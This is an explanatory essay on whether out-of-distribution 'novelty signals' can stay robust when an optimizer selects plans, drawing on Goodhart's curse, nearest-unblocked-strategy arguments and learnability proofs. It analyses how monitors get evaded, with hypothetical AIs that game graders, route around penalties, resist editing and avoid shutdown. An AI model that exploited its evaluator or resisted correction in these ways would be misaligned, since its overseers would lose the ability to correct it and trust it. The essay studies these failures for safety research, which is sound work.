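# Whether any novelty signal can stay robust against a more capable optimizer

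## What a novelty signal is and what robustness would require

A novelty signal is a numerical score with a threshold, used to detect when a machine-learning system is in a situation unlike those in which it learned a concept. The concept might be "runway", "tumour" or, in the case that most concerns AI safety researchers, "what people value". If the score passes the threshold, the system stops, asks a person or switches to a cautious default. Otherwise it keeps applying the concept as it did in training.

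Engineers want novelty signals for self-driving cars, surgical robots and aircraft, where the threat is mostly bad luck, such as fog, a dirty lens or an object missing from the training data. Robustness is harder to achieve when an optimizer chooses the situations. An optimizer is any process that selects plans, outputs or inputs because they score highly, and a powerful one searches through a great many of them. Even without aiming to defeat the signal, it may select plans that score well because a concept has failed and the signal hasn't detected the failure. People talk past each other about whether any signal can stay robust against an optimizer more capable than the signal, partly because "robust" and "more capable" each have several meanings.

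### How a concept breaks down

Most everyday concepts refer to a set of features that usually occur together. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at the company Aligned AI, uses the term model splintering for what happens when those features stop occurring together and the old label no longer fits. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. A stopped heart was once enough to establish that someone had died, but a police AI trained on that concept today would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

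The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* explains why the old test for death worked: a destroyed brain soon stopped the breathing and then the heart, while a failed heart soon destroyed the brain. A doctor who found no response, no breath and no pulse for some minutes could infer the rest. That inference became unreliable in the 1950s, when mechanical ventilators could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain was destroyed. Resuscitation and heart surgery also meant that a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed a criterion based on the brain, which people still dispute. California declared Jahi McMath dead on neurological grounds in 2013, and New Jersey declared her dead again in 2018 when her circulation failed.

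A novelty signal has a much smaller task than that committee had, because it only has to detect that the old sign no longer settles whether someone is dead, not decide what death should mean from now on. A concept breakdown is a situation in which a learned concept has stopped tracking what it was meant to track.

A concept can break down because the world changes, as the concept of death did when medicine advanced. It can also break down because a system learns to draw finer distinctions than its teachers drew, or because of the system's own actions. This last cause matters most when an optimizer is at work. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, contains a toy case. A system learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Expression and caption always agree in these pictures, so training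 doesn't determine which of them the reward is about. If the system then gains the ability to edit the writing, it can produce unsmiling faces captioned "happy".

Armstrong's essay *Reward splintering for AI design* turns this picture into a detector. It uses several candidate reward functions that all fit the labelled examples, weighted by how simple they are and how well they fit. The detector measures the gap between the weighted average of the best scores the system could reach by pursuing each candidate alone and the best score it could reach on the weighted mixture. This gap is never negative, and a gap above some threshold triggers a warning. For example, take two equally weighted candidates, "people smile" and "people tick the satisfied box", each worth at most 1. If one policy earns full marks on both, the gap is 1 − 1 = 0. If every policy that earns one reward forfeits the other,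 the best score on the mixture is 0.5 and the gap is 0.5. The detector can fail if its list of candidates is incomplete, because the gap can stay at zero when none of them mentions the feature that no longer correlates with the others.

### The usual signals

Most working signals are cruder. Machine-learning researchers study them under the name out-of-distribution detection. A density signal fits a probability model to the training data and flags inputs that are improbable under that model. A distance signal flags inputs whose internal representations in a trained network are far from those of the training examples. An ensemble signal trains several models on the same data and flags inputs on which they disagree. A signal based on the model's own uncertainty needs the least computation, and flags inputs for which a classifier's top probability is low. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of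 Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) lists another family, which compresses and rebuilds each input and relies on unfamiliar inputs being rebuilt differently from familiar ones.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common signals measure something other than novelty. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not rewarded the network for distinguishing dogs from cats, so it represented dogs much like cats. The distance signal ranked a random dog as more novel than a random familiar image about 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

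Density measures only how common an input is among familiar cases, but novelty depends on the ratio between that and how common the input is elsewhere. When Li and colleagues deliberately made one density model progressively worse, it detected unfamiliar inputs better. Disagreement between models shrinks as familiar data accumulates, even though the world still contains as many unfamiliar things. A classifier can be unsure about an ordinary photograph of two objects, yet confident about a striped texture that belongs to none of its classes.

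### Misses, false alarms and the signal that flags everything

Two rates describe how well any of these signals works. The miss rate is the share of concept breakdowns that the signal fails to flag. The false alarm rate is the share of sound, familiar cases that it flags. A breakdown that the signal fails to flag is called an accepted breakdown.

A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also stops more ordinary work. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with signals based on the model's own uncertainty, setting the threshold so that 5% of familiar images raised a false alarm. At that setting, the signals missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

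In the extreme case, a signal flags everything. It never misses a breakdown, however capable the optimizer, but it is useless because the system it guards never does anything. A claim that a signal is robust is therefore meaningful only if it also covers false alarms.

### Novelty is not the same as harm

A novelty signal can also detect novelty accurately and still fail at its purpose, because breakdowns can occur in familiar cases and some novel cases involve no breakdown.

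Armstrong's example of harmless novelty is a car in a new colour, which is unfamiliar but still a car. The old concept of death, by contrast, broke down for patients on ventilators in the 1950s who had a beating heart and a destroyed brain. A novelty signal trained on earlier medical records would probably flag such a patient, since nobody in those records had a lasting pulse without brain function. The concept also breaks down completely for a patient under anaesthetic in the middle of a heart transplant, who is alive but has no response, breath or pulse. To a signal based only on these traditional signs of death, the case would be as familiar as any could be, because the same signs appear together in every recorded death.

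Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of an image classifier's mistakes a perfect novelty detector would catch. They simulated the detector by giving it the true answer about which images came from outside the familiar data. Even when the outside images showed objects of unseen classes, where the classifier cannot be right, the detector missed more than 7% of all mistakes in most of the tests, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar data. An ordinary misclassification is milder than a concept breakdown, but in both cases a perfect novelty detector would not be a perfect failure detector.

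Their work also shows that the word "novel" is vague. One classifier was right on 93.7% of its normal test images. As the experimenters brightened the images in steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and no step marks where familiar images end and novel ones begin. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. By that standard, a flag on the repainted car is also a false alarm, though the narrower rate defined above excludes it because that rate covers only familiar cases.

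*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into a framework for systems that find the runway as an aircraft lands. The framework has separate monitors for operating conditions outside those the engineers specified, inputs unlike the training data, and signs that the model itself is going wrong.

### Robustness as a game

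Cryptographers define security by describing a game and stating how often an attacker may win it. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness for classifiers in the same way. A challenger trains a classifier and draws a fresh input. An attacker, who can query the classifier, alters that input slightly and wins if the classifier mislabels the result. In one version, the classifier may answer "tampered" instead of giving a label, and the attacker must avoid that answer too. The classifier is robust if no attacker in a stated class wins much more often than some base rate.

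The game adapts to novelty signals with little change:

1. The designer studies familiar cases, builds a score *s* and fixes a threshold *t*.
2. An optimizer from a stated class *C* gets whatever access to the signal that class allows, and returns a plan *x*.
3. The optimizer wins if *x* is a concept breakdown and *s(x)* ≤ *t*, so that no flag goes up.

The signal is robust against *C*, with bounds ε and δ, when both of these hold:

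- for every optimizer in *C*, Pr[*x* is a breakdown and *s(x)* ≤ *t*] ≤ ε;
- for sound, familiar cases, Pr[*s(x)* > *t*] ≤ δ.

A signal that flags everything has ε = 0 but δ = 1. A signal is useful only if both are small.

An optimizer can win without any hostile purpose. For example, one built to maximise profit wins if it stumbles on an accepted breakdown. The optimizer also doesn't have to stay close to a given starting point. Work on classifiers needs that restriction because an attacker could otherwise replace the picture of a cat with a real picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. The restriction isn't needed here because a sound plan never counts as a win.

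The miss rate is an average over some population of breakdowns, while ε concerns the one plan that the optimizer returns. A signal that misses only one breakdown in a million can still have an ε close to 1 if the optimizer reliably returns that one. The case against fixed signals starts from this difference and needs four premises to conclude that ε is high: selection bears on the signal, missed cases exist, the optimizer can reach them, and they score higher on its objective than sound plans.

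The definition assumes that there is a fact of the matter about whether *x* is a breakdown. This assumption is reasonable for a classifier faced with a dog, but competent people disagree about borderline cases of "death" or "what people value". A bound on ε is therefore only as meaningful as the definition of breakdown behind it.

### What "more capable" can mean

The class *C* accounts for capability. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an attack's capability by the attacker's knowledge of the problem, the constraints on what the attack may change, and the computational effort it needs. For an optimizer that makes plans, it helps to distinguish four senses of capability.

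One way an optimizer can be more capable is by searching more, which means scoring more candidate plans before picking the best. This doesn't require any understanding, since a program can search a lot just by writing ten thousand random drafts and keeping the one that scores highest.

An optimizer with more computation can do more work of any kind, including working backwards from the signal's code to find an input that scores below the threshold. This overlaps with scoring more candidates, since scoring takes computation, but an optimizer could score only ten plans and spend a month of computing on each. Of the senses of "more capable", computation has the most developed theory. Garg and colleagues construct a learning problem in which every input carries a digital signature, a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic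 assumptions, attackers with realistic computing power cannot forge a signature, so the check detects their tampering. An attacker with unlimited computation can evade detection by trying every possible signature until one is valid.

An optimizer with a better model of the world than the signal's designer can predict consequences more accurately. It can use those predictions to find ways to separate features that the designer has only seen together, such as the smile and the caption, and to cause failures that the designer never thought to test for.

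Robustness also depends on how much the optimizer knows about the signal. Security researchers grade this knowledge from white-box access, where the attacker has the full design and parameters, through black-box access, where it may only be able to submit queries, down to no access at all. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends assuming full knowledge, following Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one without it, but not the reverse.

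In practice, a signal can be robust in one of these senses but not another. It might withstand any realistic amount of blind sampling but fail immediately against a modest program that has read its source code. "Robust against a more capable optimizer" is therefore not a definite claim until someone specifies what the optimizer can do.

### Who moves first

In the game above, the designer moves first. The signal is fixed in the sense that the designer chooses it before the optimizer moves and does not change it afterwards. The claim at stake is that one signal works against every optimizer in the class (∃*s* ∀*O*). A similarly worded but much weaker claim is that for every optimizer some signal works (∀*O* ∃*s*).

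The weak claim can be nearly trivial to satisfy. If the designer already knows an optimizer's plan, and that plan is a breakdown, the designer can add it to the list of things to flag. This works against that optimizer but gives no assurance about the next one. Much practical evidence for a signal is of this kind, because the designer knew the attacks before tuning the defence. The two claims become more similar when a single optimizer can read the signal before choosing its plan, because it can then adapt the plan to whatever signal it finds.

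*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of the difference. Each input is three encrypted copies of the same bit, each under its own key, and the classifier has to recover the bit. The keys are so large that a compact classifier can store only one. An attacker may tamper with one copy, and a rule determines which copy that is.

If the designer knows the rule in advance, the classifier can simply store the key to a protected copy and read that copy. If the attacker instead picks the rule after the classifier is finished, it can find out which copy the classifier reads, by trial and error if necessary, and replace that copy with an encryption of the opposite bit. The classifier then gets the answer wrong every time. So no single compact classifier works for every rule, even though each rule has one that works.

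The example also contains two ways to withstand the attack. First, a classifier big enough to hold all three keys can decrypt every copy and take the majority, which is right whichever copy the attacker altered. In the full version of the construction, with the sample figures that Döttling and colleagues give, a classifier that withstands every rule must be at least 250 times as large as one built for a known rule. Second, a learner can store all its training data and train only once it has the altered input and the rule, so that it acts after the attacker. Guarantees for systems that may abstain, declining to judge a case and referring it elsewhere, also rely on acting after the attacker.

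## The argument that a stronger optimizer defeats any fixed signal

If the designer has to fix the signal before the optimizer moves, there is a short argument that a strong enough optimizer wins. Picture a system that generates candidate plans, discards the ones the signal flags and carries out the highest-scoring plan left. The argument needs four premises:

1. Pressure: the optimizer returns whichever plan scores highest among those the signal accepts.
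2. Missed cases: the signal accepts some concept breakdowns.
3. Reach: the optimizer's search turns up at least one of these accepted breakdowns.
4. Payoff: that breakdown scores higher than every sound plan the search turns up.

If all four hold, an accepted breakdown is among the candidates, no sound plan outscores it, and the optimizer returns the top scorer. The plan it returns is therefore an accepted breakdown, and ε is close to 1 however low the signal's miss rate is. Capability matters mainly for reach, because a wider search is more likely to find an accepted breakdown.

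The conclusion does not follow if any one of the premises is dropped. If the optimizer picks at random among accepted plans, it returns an accepted breakdown only as often as one occurs among them. If the signal catches every breakdown, there are no accepted breakdowns for the optimizer to find. If accepted breakdowns exist but no feasible search can find them, they do no harm, just as a forged digital signature does no harm while nobody can produce one. And if a sound plan scores higher than every accepted breakdown, the optimizer chooses the sound plan.

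Each proposed solution therefore targets particular premises of the argument. Limiting how hard the optimizer searches weakens both pressure and reach. Making the missed cases computationally infeasible to find puts them out of the optimizer's reach. A checker that accepts a plan only with a valid proof of its safety should have no missed cases. Two other proposals drop the assumption that the signal is fixed. One is to judge a plan after the optimizer has chosen it, so the optimizer can't look up the missed cases in advance. The other is to strengthen the detector along with the optimizer, in the hope that the optimizer's reach never catches up. Some researchers want to remove the pressure by building systems that don't search for high scores in this way.

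### Ten thousand plans

Suppose the search produces 10,000 candidate plans, 100 of which are breakdowns, and every breakdown outscores every sound plan. The signal misses each breakdown with probability 1%, independently of the others. It catches all 100 with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the best accepted plan is a breakdown about 63% of the time. With 100,000 candidates and 1,000 breakdowns, that probability rises above 99.99%.

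If the system had picked one of the 10,000 plans at random, the chance of an accepted breakdown would have been 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, so the signal would have looked excellent in a test on random plans. To hold the risk at 1% under selection, the miss rate has to fall by the same factor that the search grows, to about one breakdown in 10,000 in the smaller search and one in 100,000 in the larger.

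The risk depends heavily on what the system does after a flag. The highest-scoring of the 10,000 plans is a breakdown, and the signal catches it 99% of the time. If the system stopped at its first flag, the risk would be only 1%, but the system would also do nothing 99% of the time. The risk rises to 63% because the system keeps moving to the next-best plan until one is not flagged. This retrying alone puts pressure on the signal, even if nobody trained the optimizer against it.

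The risk of a miss also depends on whether misses are independent. If the signal either catches every breakdown or, with probability 1%, misses them all, the risk is 1% whether there are 100 breakdowns or 1,000. Real misses probably fall between this extreme and full independence, and come in clumps. For example, a signal based on the traditional signs of death would miss every patient in the middle of a heart transplant but might catch nearly every patient on a ventilator. When misses cluster like this, the risk depends less on the size of the search than on whether it reaches a blind spot.

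Different kinds of optimizer may also favour different behaviour. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways of optimizing a language model against an imperfect evaluator: updating its weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompts. In a small example with a finite set of outputs, the behaviour each method favoured depended on where the scoring defect was. Wahi also shows that distance alone can't universally rank the methods by their vulnerability to such defects.

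### Pressure without intent

An optimizer that selects on score alone will favour accepted breakdowns whenever they score well. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, starts with the same effect in auctions. Even if each bidder's estimate of an item's value is right on average, the winner probably overestimated it. The optimizer's curse extends this "winner's curse" to any choice among options with uncertain values.

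Arbital's example has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are right on average, but if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about 90% of the time.

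Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent maximizes a measure U that its designers hoped would match their true values V. A powerful search for high U tends to end up where U is higher than V, even if the two agree on average.

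The curse applies to warnings as well as to scores. One proposal is to make an AI uncertain about its target and cautious wherever its uncertainty is high. This uncertainty acts as a novelty signal, and it works as long as the AI is uncertain wherever U and V diverge. Arbital points out that a wide search will select the cases where they diverge and the AI is not uncertain. In those cases, the AI may have underestimated its own uncertainty, or it may be rightly certain about a target that the designers defined wrongly.

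The article illustrates the second possibility with an AI whose designers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is uncertain about the target and pays attention when people object. Later it scans a brain and works out that the target, as defined, implies that it should feed people heroin. It is no longer uncertain, so a person shouting "stop" tells it nothing new about the target. The extra capability disables the warning without any wider search, because the warning depended on the AI's ignorance.

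A more cautious signal brings back the problem of false alarms. Arbital warns that enough uncertainty to cover every divergence might keep the AI from ever acting. The programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that seem safe, and the search would find whatever they had overlooked in those cases.

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides some measurements of unintended pressure in aircraft design. Optimizers and AI agents designed wings, each described by 38 numbers. A learned model predicted each wing's ratio of lift to drag in about a second. A fluid-dynamics simulation, averaging about 30 processor-core hours, then tested the most promising candidates. The simulation can fail, for instance when the software can't build a valid mesh around the wing. An optimizer gains nothing from a failed simulation, yet 4,009 of the 6,629 requests returned no score. The learned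 model often predicted strong performance in the same regions where the simulation was unreliable.

Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict these failures, which makes them a rough stand-in for a novelty signal. A classifier's score is how often it ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, so guessing would score 0.5. In cross-validation on the source data, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71. On the optimizers' own proposals, they scored from 0.41, which is worse than guessing, to 0.75, depending on the task and the model. The cross-validation scores did not predict this spread. A failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing is bad, so this is weaker than evidence about concept breakdowns.

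The same gap can occur even with unlimited data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) analyses a linear model that predicts outcomes from the strength of a treatment. The model's average error on historical cases can be arbitrarily small while its prediction for the treatment with the best predicted outcome remains far too optimistic. Choosing that treatment leads to a strength at which the model is much less accurate, and which has little effect on the average historical error.

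### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why designers may not converge on a robust signal by flagging each breakdown as they discover it. If a search ranks plan X highest and the designers penalize X, the next-best plan is often a close variant of X that narrowly avoids the penalty.

The article describes an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty. It moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the list. When the programmers penalize giving people any psychoactive drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans, then to run an advertising campaign. After one more penalty it goes back to helping with the garbage and seems safe. Then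 it becomes capable enough that nobody can edit it against its will, and it finds a way to make human brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

The sequence shows why a period without failures is poor evidence that a fixed signal is robust. Each patch worked for the plans the AI could consider at the time, then failed once it could consider more. Similarly, when tax or banking rules outlaw a scheme, people often bring it back in a form that barely complies.

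Arbital lists three conditions for the problem. The system must be searching, so that blocking one plan leads it to another that serves the same purpose. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the neighbouring plans. The designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent to the centre. Chess does not meet the third, because its rules define exactly which final positions are wins. A fixed signal can therefore be perfectly robust in a small or fully specified domain. For richer domains, Arbital suggests listing approved strategies instead of forbidden ones.

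Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* connects the problem to the payoff premise. The AI was maximizing some reward when it chose the behaviour its designers later banned, so the banned behaviour probably earned a high reward. A similar behaviour that the ban doesn't cover will probably earn nearly as much.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed with most of this in a comment on the Arbital article, but he took it as a reason to reject the whole design. A system that maximizes X while avoiding an improvised list of bad cases looked hopeless to him from the start. The article's author suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich space of plans.

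### Building a system that doesn't look for the gaps

Turner and Baker (2022) develop that objection into a case against the pressure premise in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. They argue against a design in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor mainly or only pursues a high grade.

They compare two children. The first cares only about plans that his model of his mother would rate highly. As he gets smarter, he might discover that writing strange runes on a blackboard with his head tilted 63 degrees makes the modelled mother give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. If she also had a list of suspicious signs, he would only need to find a high-scoring plan without them. The second child cares about working hard. He also compares plans and sometimes picks a bad one by mistake, but he has no reason to seek out plans that fool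 his own judgement, because being fooled would make him work less hard.

A reader of the essay suggested using many graders and choosing plans they agree on, an approach similar to an ensemble signal. Turner replied that one part of the system would still be trying to trick the others.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* makes a similar argument about design, saying that an advanced AI should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. Safety measures would still serve as fallbacks, just as a nuclear plant has a containment shell even though its operators don't plan on a meltdown. On both views, if a system never searches for what its evaluator misses, the evaluator can be good enough even if it would fail in the worst case. A novelty signal would then mostly have to catch unintended mistakes.

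How much pressure a signal faces seems to depend on the design. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, considers helper systems that train or monitor a main AI. The main AI is more likely to exploit a helper whose output directly supplies its training signal. Exploitation is less likely when the main AI's goal is largely independent of the helper's output, as may be the case if the helper is a tool for inspecting the main AI's internals.

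Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to debates on AI safety, replied to Turner and Baker that ordinary search already applies dangerous pressure. People invent crazy ideologies and join cults without trying to fool themselves, often while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. He argued that dangerous ideas are so common that even people's limited search often turns them up somewhere in a society. An AI as competent as a society might have to search as much as a society does.

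The figures from the worked example show how this could happen. Suppose a planner considers five plans per decision, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an accepted breakdown that outscores the rest. The risk is about 0.05% per decision but about 39% over 1,000 decisions, even though each search is small.

Turner granted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought, but maintained that coming across them by chance differs from searching for them. Dai also pointed out that charitable funders face proposals optimized to win them over, and respond by making their evaluation harder to fool. Turner accepted this for a world already full of other people with their own aims, but argued that someone designing a system from scratch shouldn't put such an adversary inside it.

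Designers might not be able to keep unwanted searches out of a system. Arbital concedes that many of the searches people want contain smaller searches they don't want. A capable system looking for ways to fetch coffee will by default also look for ways to avoid being shut down, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The article calls how to implement its own principle a major open problem. Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* raises a related concern about AIs whose safety rests on motives other than achieving outcomes. If such an AI also has a long-term goal, it may find the nearest unblocked strategy that its other motives permit. A commenter on Turner and Baker's essay noted that two children could extend the same lessons about hard work in different ways, both consistent with what their mother taught.

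The dispute between Turner and Dai depends on how often accepted breakdowns appear among the plans that a system generates in good faith, and how that share changes with capability. An experimenter could take a system that has no incentive to satisfy its novelty signal, give it larger and larger planning budgets, and measure the share of its chosen plans that are accepted breakdowns. A share that stayed low would support Turner. If it rose nearly as fast as in a system trained to get past the signal, the distinction between stumbling on breakdowns and hunting for them would offer little protection. The retrying in the worked example suggests that a fair test can't let the system simply replace each flagged plan with its next idea, because that would reintroduce the pressure to get past the signal.

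### When breakdowns outscore sound plans

The payoff premise is easy to overlook because the worked example assumes it. Suppose instead that breakdowns and sound plans draw their scores from the same distribution. Of 10,000 candidates, the signal accepts about one breakdown and, ignoring false alarms, 9,900 sound plans, so the best accepted plan is a breakdown in only about one search in 10,000. Searching 100,000 plans doesn't change that, because the numbers of accepted breakdowns and accepted sound plans both increase tenfold. A stronger optimizer gains an advantage over the signal only if breakdowns are overrepresented among the highest scores.

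A plan's score can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the plan's true value and ξ is the error. An optimizer selects plans with M above some threshold m. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of raising m depends critically on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the score further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

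Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that depend on the true value. When G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more, the expected true value keeps rising with the threshold, approximately as

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (Var G + Cov) / (Var G + Var ξ + 2 Cov),

where Cov is the covariance between true value and error. If Var G is 4, Var ξ is 1 and the covariance is zero, each extra point of score brings about 0.8 points of true value. The optimizer overestimates its chosen plan by more and more, yet the plan keeps getting better. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

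Heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values far more often than a bell curve predicts, can reverse the result. In their example, true values average 1 and the largest errors tend to belong to the least valuable plans. For one choice of parameters, their formula implies that plans scoring above 20 have an average true value of about 1/400, because the optimizer is then selecting for error.

It also matters which outcomes score highest. In an example from Arbital, an AI maximizes smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Truly happy people would smile more than people do now, so good outcomes score above average, but tiny molecular smiley faces would score roughly 10^30 times higher. A mild search might therefore improve people's lives, while an unlimited one would end with the smiley faces. According to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse,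 and the results on tails supply only part of them.

Designers can try to remove this incentive by discounting uncertain scores, which is the standard Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse. In the example with ten actions, a planner given the standard deviations and sensible priors would discount a huge estimate for one of the highly uncertain actions. The remedy relies on accurate priors and uncertainty estimates, and a wide enough search will find cases where those are wrong.

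A novelty signal can also help without catching every error, provided it catches the large ones. Suppose it flags every plan whose score is off by more than some amount k. Among the plans it accepts, the one with the highest score is then worth at most 2k less than the best one, because its score may be too high by k and the best plan's score too low by k. This bound holds however many plans the optimizer searches, but it fails if the signal accepts even one reachable plan with a large enough error.

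## Whether every fixed signal must miss some cases

A fixed signal misses no cases if it flags everything, and a more selective one can also catch every case in a domain as small as noughts and crosses, where every position can be listed. The question is harder for useful signals in domains that nobody can list in full. The designer then has to infer from familiar cases what an unfamiliar one would look like, and that inference has proven limits even without an optimizer. The known results are worse when someone chooses inputs to defeat the signal, but most of them concern small changes to images, which may not resemble what a planner does.

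### What a perfect density model leaves open

Density signals often fail in practice, and researchers have tended to blame errors in the model of the familiar data. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that these signals can fail even when the model is perfect.

But probability density depends on how the designer measures each case. Suppose a workshop cuts square tiles with sides of up to 1 metre, and the density of the side length x is 2x. The density is then 1.8 at 0.9 metres and 0.2 at 0.1 metres. A signal that flags densities below 0.2 would flag tiles with sides under 0.1 metres, which make up 1% of the output.

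The workshop could instead record each tile's area. The chance that an area is below z is the chance that the side is below √z, which is (√z)² = z. Areas are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1 square metre, and every tile has a density of 1. The tiles are the same and the records contain the same information, but the signal no longer singles out small tiles.

On a line, a change of scale can make any positive density p uniform. Replacing each value x with the cumulative distribution function F(x), the share of familiar cases at or below x, stretches the line around x by a factor of F′(x) = p(x), so the density becomes p(x)/p(x) = 1 at every point. In several dimensions, the same method works one coordinate at a time, using each coordinate's distribution conditional on the ones before it.

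Le Lan and Dinh also prove that for any continuous positive score that stays above some minimum, there are coordinates in which the density equals that score, and that changing only one dimension is enough to reach them. A change of coordinates can therefore even reverse the ranking, making the outliers look the most ordinary. Requiring a well-understood distribution doesn't help, because in two or more dimensions a transformation can swap an ordinary point with an outlier and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

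Density can fail to track novelty even when nobody picks coordinates to sabotage the detector, because the coordinates usually come from a camera, a file format or a trained network, none of which was chosen to make density track novelty. Le Lan and Dinh generated a picture in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black and a few are white. A viewer would see the white pixels as the unusual ones, but a density signal flags only one particular dark grey. It rates the white pixels as normal as the black ones because the whites all fall within a tiny range of colour values, while the blacks are spread over a range 1,000 times as large.

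High dimensions cause a separate problem, because a density signal can rank an extremely unusual case as the most normal one possible. Suppose 1,000 independent measurements each follow a standard bell curve. The density is highest where every measurement equals its average of 0, so the signal ranks a case at that point as the most normal. But a random case lies about √1,000, or 31.6, units from that point, and hardly ever more than 3 units nearer or farther. The centre is about 10^217 times as dense as a typical case, yet the region around it is so small that no sample anyone could collect would include a case near it.

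Some researchers address this with a typicality test, which flags cases whose log density is far above or below the average. The test catches the anomaly at the centre, but it also depends on the choice of coordinates, because a transformation that gives every point a density of 1 makes every point typical.

Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the designer's assumptions explicit, for example by dividing a case's density under the familiar data by its density under some background distribution. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Li and colleagues identified novelty with this kind of ratio. But to compute it, the designer has to guess how unfamiliar cases are distributed, and the signal may miss whatever the guess leaves out.

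A density signal might catch every breakdown in well-chosen coordinates, so none of this proves that it must miss some. But no amount of data about familiar cases can show whether the coordinates are well chosen.

### Learning novelty from familiar cases alone

Density is only one way to build a signal. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether any learning procedure can detect novel data after seeing only familiar data. They call detection learnable if some procedure's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as the data grows, for every pairing of familiar and novel distributions in a stated family.

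If the family contains every possible pairing, detection is not learnable for any set of rules with more than one way of dividing familiar from novel, because familiar and novel cases can overlap. Suppose familiar readings are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and novel ones from 1 to 3, so a reading between 1 and 2 could be either. The rule with the fewest errors flags that range if most cases are novel and accepts it if most are familiar. A learner that has never met a novel case has no way to determine which kind is more common.

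The simplest argument for missed cases is that novel and ordinary cases can overlap. A heart transplant patient shows the same traditional signs as the dead, so a signal based on those signs must flag both or neither, however it computes the score. It therefore either raises a false alarm at every ordinary death or misses the transplant patient.

Better measurements can remove the overlap, so Fang and colleagues also consider pairings in which no input can be both familiar and novel. They prove that detection is still unlearnable when the available rules are limited in variety, some of them accept infinitely many inputs, and every input is flagged by at least one rule. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions. A limited set of rules can't fit every possible boundary between familiar and novel, and the learner has no novel examples to show which boundary is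 correct. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for signals that only have to rank novel cases above familiar ones.

They also identify conditions under which learning succeeds. For standard fully connected networks, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping pairings if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This offers limited reassurance, because a finite set of inputs can still be too large for any training set to cover a noticeable part of it. For example, there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels for each of three colours.

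A more practical condition applies when there are only finitely many familiar distributions, as when engineers work with a handful of datasets. If the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single rule can come as close as desired to the lowest possible error on the familiar data and every novel distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere, but they think detection is learnable for images when the novel images clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style.

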